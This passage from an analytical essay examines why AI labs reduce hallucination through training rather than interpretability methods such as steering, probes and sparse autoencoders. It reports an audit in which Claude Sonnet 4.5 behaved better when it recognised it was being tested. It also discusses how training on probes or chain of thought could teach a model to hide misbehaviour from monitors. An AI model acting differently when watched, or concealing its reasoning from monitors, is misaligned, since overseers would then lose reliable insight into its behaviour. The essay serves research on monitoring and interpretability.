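To identify the cause of a decline, a laboratory could run an ablation, in which it trains the same model again without one ingredient, such as a reward for abstaining, and compares the two versions on the same questions. The OpenAI and Anthropic system cards discussed above report no such experiment for hallucination, and outsiders can't run one without the weights and training data. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, asks for more transparency about how laboratories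 detect and reduce deception during training and deployment. Similar transparency about hallucination would help outsiders tell whether a company that doesn't mention internal signals used them.

### Missing facts, running costs and incentives

Training may lead partly because steering can't supply facts a model lacks, which would explain why Roy and colleagues' steering corrected no wrong answers. Some of the progress comes from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, answered nearly twice as many AA-Omniscience questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, a gain that steering is very unlikely to have produced.

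But this doesn't explain why a laboratory would choose training over steering to make a model abstain, since abstaining requires no new facts. Much of Google's improvement between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came from declining questions. Fine-tuning is also a risky way to add facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it. Pretraining and retrieval have the clear advantage in adding facts.

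Operational complexity may also be a reason. A fine-tuned model runs on the same software as its predecessor, whereas steering requires someone to choose a layer, a strength and perhaps a gate, then apply them to every request. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) warns that added complexity means more settings to tune, more code and more places for bugs. This burden is greatest for techniques that run in production.

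Still, the computation needed to run these methods can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI already monitors GPT-5.6 Sol's activations for unsafe content, and a linear probe needs very little computation. Steering doesn't always require changing activations at run time either, since CASAL trains the effect of steering into the weights.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. A classifier for dangerous requests only has to act in a small share of conversations, but a hallucination probe has to score every name and date. At a threshold where Obeso and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, an answer with 50 correct names and dates would contain about five false alarms.

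Rewards also act directly on the incentive to guess, whereas steering leaves that incentive in place and is meant to counteract its effects. In the TruthRL experiments, changing only the reward for abstaining removed more than half of the wrong answers in every setting. Of the explanations so far, this one has the best support from controlled experiments.

However, a reward needs some way to judge whether an answer is true. For long answers, this takes an expert or a language model that searches the web, which Prasad and colleagues consider too slow and expensive for large-scale reinforcement learning. They used probes instead because probes are cheaper. A reward for abstaining is also not always necessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did slightly better than TruthRL by training a model only for accuracy and using a probe to withhold doubtful answers.

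It's also unclear how far laboratories have changed the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 AI Index, which reports that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". If the main benchmarks still favour guessing, a laboratory has to reward abstention on its own initiative. OpenAI's reward for admitting that a tool is broken is the clearest disclosed example.

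### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Laboratories may also have avoided interpretability because some of its best-known tools did badly in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of negative results on sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of the previous year studying. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations *h* as

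*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is how active it is and *b* is a constant. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept the model uses, but nobody has a list of the true concepts to check against. Smith and colleagues therefore tested whether the features were useful for a task that people outside interpretability care about.

The chosen task was detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe uses all of *h*, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few features should be less prone to this and might work better on unfamiliar prompts.

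To test this, they trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on about 3,900 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

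Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on *ĥ* instead of *h*. It too did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. They could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many other concepts.

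The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe, since it could otherwise have wrongly relied on them.

Other researchers had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods worked about as well. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, apparent improvements repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features, and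 the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

The Google DeepMind team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because of negative results from other groups, including Wu and colleagues' finding that prompting and fine-tuning steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Smith and colleagues still recommend the tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

These results are weaker evidence against interpretability in general. The winning baseline, a simple linear probe, also reads the model's activations, and Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it worked. They recommend such probes for monitoring frontier models with little compute. Their results are a reason not to build a hallucination detector from a few autoencoder features, but not a reason to avoid probes like those of Obeso and colleagues. They also tested a different task, detecting harmful intent, which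 a model can judge from the prompt, whereas a hallucination detector has to judge whether the model knows a particular fact.

### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and now recommends choosing a practical problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. The team thinks it learned too little from measuring how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, because nobody knew what a given improvement meant in practice.

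Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

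Google DeepMind considers this a good problem for steering because realistic tests that the model can't recognise as tests are hard to write. It adds that fine-tuning or better data is often enough for other problems. Hallucination on short factual questions seems to be one of them, since a developer can easily collect thousands of questions with known answers. Long answers are more like the audit in that good data is hard to produce, because labelling every claim is expensive.

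The team had also supervised Ferrando and Obeso's discovery of features for known and unknown entities, which is one of the clearest explanations of hallucination. The team values this work more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal something unexpected than for what it taught about hallucination, and doesn't present it mainly as a way to fix the problem.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), though he stresses that the views are his own. He compares it to using a debugger instead of printing a program's values one at a time. A developer who knows why a fix works can better predict whether it will work on a later model, or at least notice a problem before the fix fails.

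This argument is relevant to abstention training, which can fail on new subjects or when a developer removes one line from the prompt. But the understanding Gao wants is still far off. He reports that newer methods can explain a simple behaviour with about six attention channels and neurons, whereas a 2022 explanation needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. The newer result comes from models trained to be easy to interpret, not from existing ones. Gao also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

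*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparing interpretability with simple baselines is unfair. Interpretability has overhead that the baselines don't, so the comparison selects for research that beats a baseline rather than research that produces understanding. This is a reasonable worry about how to fund science, but it matters less to a developer who wants fewer false answers, for whom the overhead is real and beating the baseline is the goal.

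A third approach could meet some of both sides' aims. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. Researchers can inspect the concepts and check the answers against what the model does.

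### Keeping internal signals for monitoring

Even if probes work, a laboratory might keep them out of training so that it can trust them as monitors. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best-known statement of this policy in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on any technique for inspecting that process. Otherwise the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour from the technique. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) raises the same concern about using lie-detector probe scores as a training penalty.

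A reader of Nanda's essay explains why a model's internals might deserve special protection. If a developer trains on the model's behaviour and the model learns to conceal something, the developer can still look for it in the written reasoning and then in the activations. If the developer also trains on the activations, there is nowhere left to look. Finding nothing in the activations might then mean only that they have become misleading.

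Anthropic has a related policy, but it applies to written reasoning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic confirms that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic may not have followed the policy consistently. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed this reasoning to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It attributes an earlier case, in Opus 4, to unclear priorities.

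A rule about written reasoning doesn't show that Anthropic has a similar rule for activations. Nanda says the current convention allows training on behaviour and discourages training on written reasoning, while "no one can be bothered with the internals". If he is right, the lack of training on internals is due more to inconvenience than to policy.

Nanda also disputes the case for a ban. All training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle why a measure based on activations must be worse than one based on behaviour. He worries more about developers retraining the probe repeatedly during training, because the model could end up with activations that no probe can read. If they keep the probe fixed, they could probably train a new one afterwards. He also doubts that internal signals are reliable enough yet to serve as the final check, and calls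 their use in Anthropic's system cards experimental.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* proposes, as a compromise, that developers may train on one measure if they keep others for checking, as long as those are unlikely to fail in the same way. These could be probes trained on other data or at other layers. The essay also cites evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make some probes less accurate even when the reward doesn't use them. Keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable.

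The risk of training on a hallucination probe depends largely on how closely the probe resembles the monitor that a laboratory wants to protect. A lie detector detects statements that the model represents as false, while a hallucination probe also has to catch sincere mistakes. The two may use overlapping signals, so training on one could weaken the other. A developer could check for this by running the lie detector on the same known lies before and after training.

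The Sonnet 4.5 audit and OpenAI's classifiers show that laboratories use internal signals for monitoring. The evidence that they avoid training on these signals to keep them useful for monitoring is much weaker.

### Explaining, choosing and delivering a fix

Training and interpretability overlap. Prasad and colleagues' probes supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, so both contributed to the 10% reduction that remains without the probes running. Reward models, which laboratories have long used to train models on human preferences, are also similar to probes, according to the discussion of Nanda's essay. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer that turns its final activations into a score. The main difference is that developers usually train the whole reward model to predict preferences, whereas a probe reads a signal already present in a model's activations.

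Interpretability can also change what a model learns from its training data. In a project that Google DeepMind supervised, researchers removed directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. This helped stop a model from learning a misleading pattern, with no change to the data. Preventative steering with persona vectors uses a similar idea.

The familiarity features in Gemma 2 suggest that training may work by changing the mechanisms that interpretability research describes. Researchers could test this more directly by measuring how active the "known entity" features must be for a model to answer, before and after abstention training. If training mainly raises that threshold, steering the original model by the same amount should reproduce most of the change in its behavior.

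In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. For hallucination, interpretability could explain a failure, help a developer choose a fix or provide the fix itself, and the evidence differs for each use.

| Role | Evidence on hallucination | Main weakness |
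|---|---|---|
| Explaining the failure | Familiarity features in Gemma 2 and the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Explains why a model guesses better than why it gives a particular wrong answer |
| Choosing the remedy | *Purging the Gray Zone*, which uses internal representations to select data for abstention training | Few examples |
| Delivering the remedy | Steering towards refusal, probes that withhold answers, and rewards based on probes | Tests on open models, often with a loss of correct answers |

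The evidence for interpretability is strongest when it is used to explain a model's behaviour. Steering the familiarity features changed whether Gemma 2 answered, so these features help determine its behaviour. The evidence is weakest for using interpretability to choose a remedy, although Smith and colleagues' discovery of the bracket pattern shows that a poor detector can still help improve a dataset.

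In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University argues that interpretability has already led to improvements that people don't associate with it. For example, researchers in 2013 used a new method for interpreting image classifiers to build one that was the best of its time. His examples don't concern hallucination, but the same could happen there. Suppose a developer finds from the activations that a model guesses most often when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. The developer adds obscure questions about famous people to the abstention training, and the hallucination rate falls. The system card would correctly credit training, but readers couldn't know that interpretability had guided the choice of questions.
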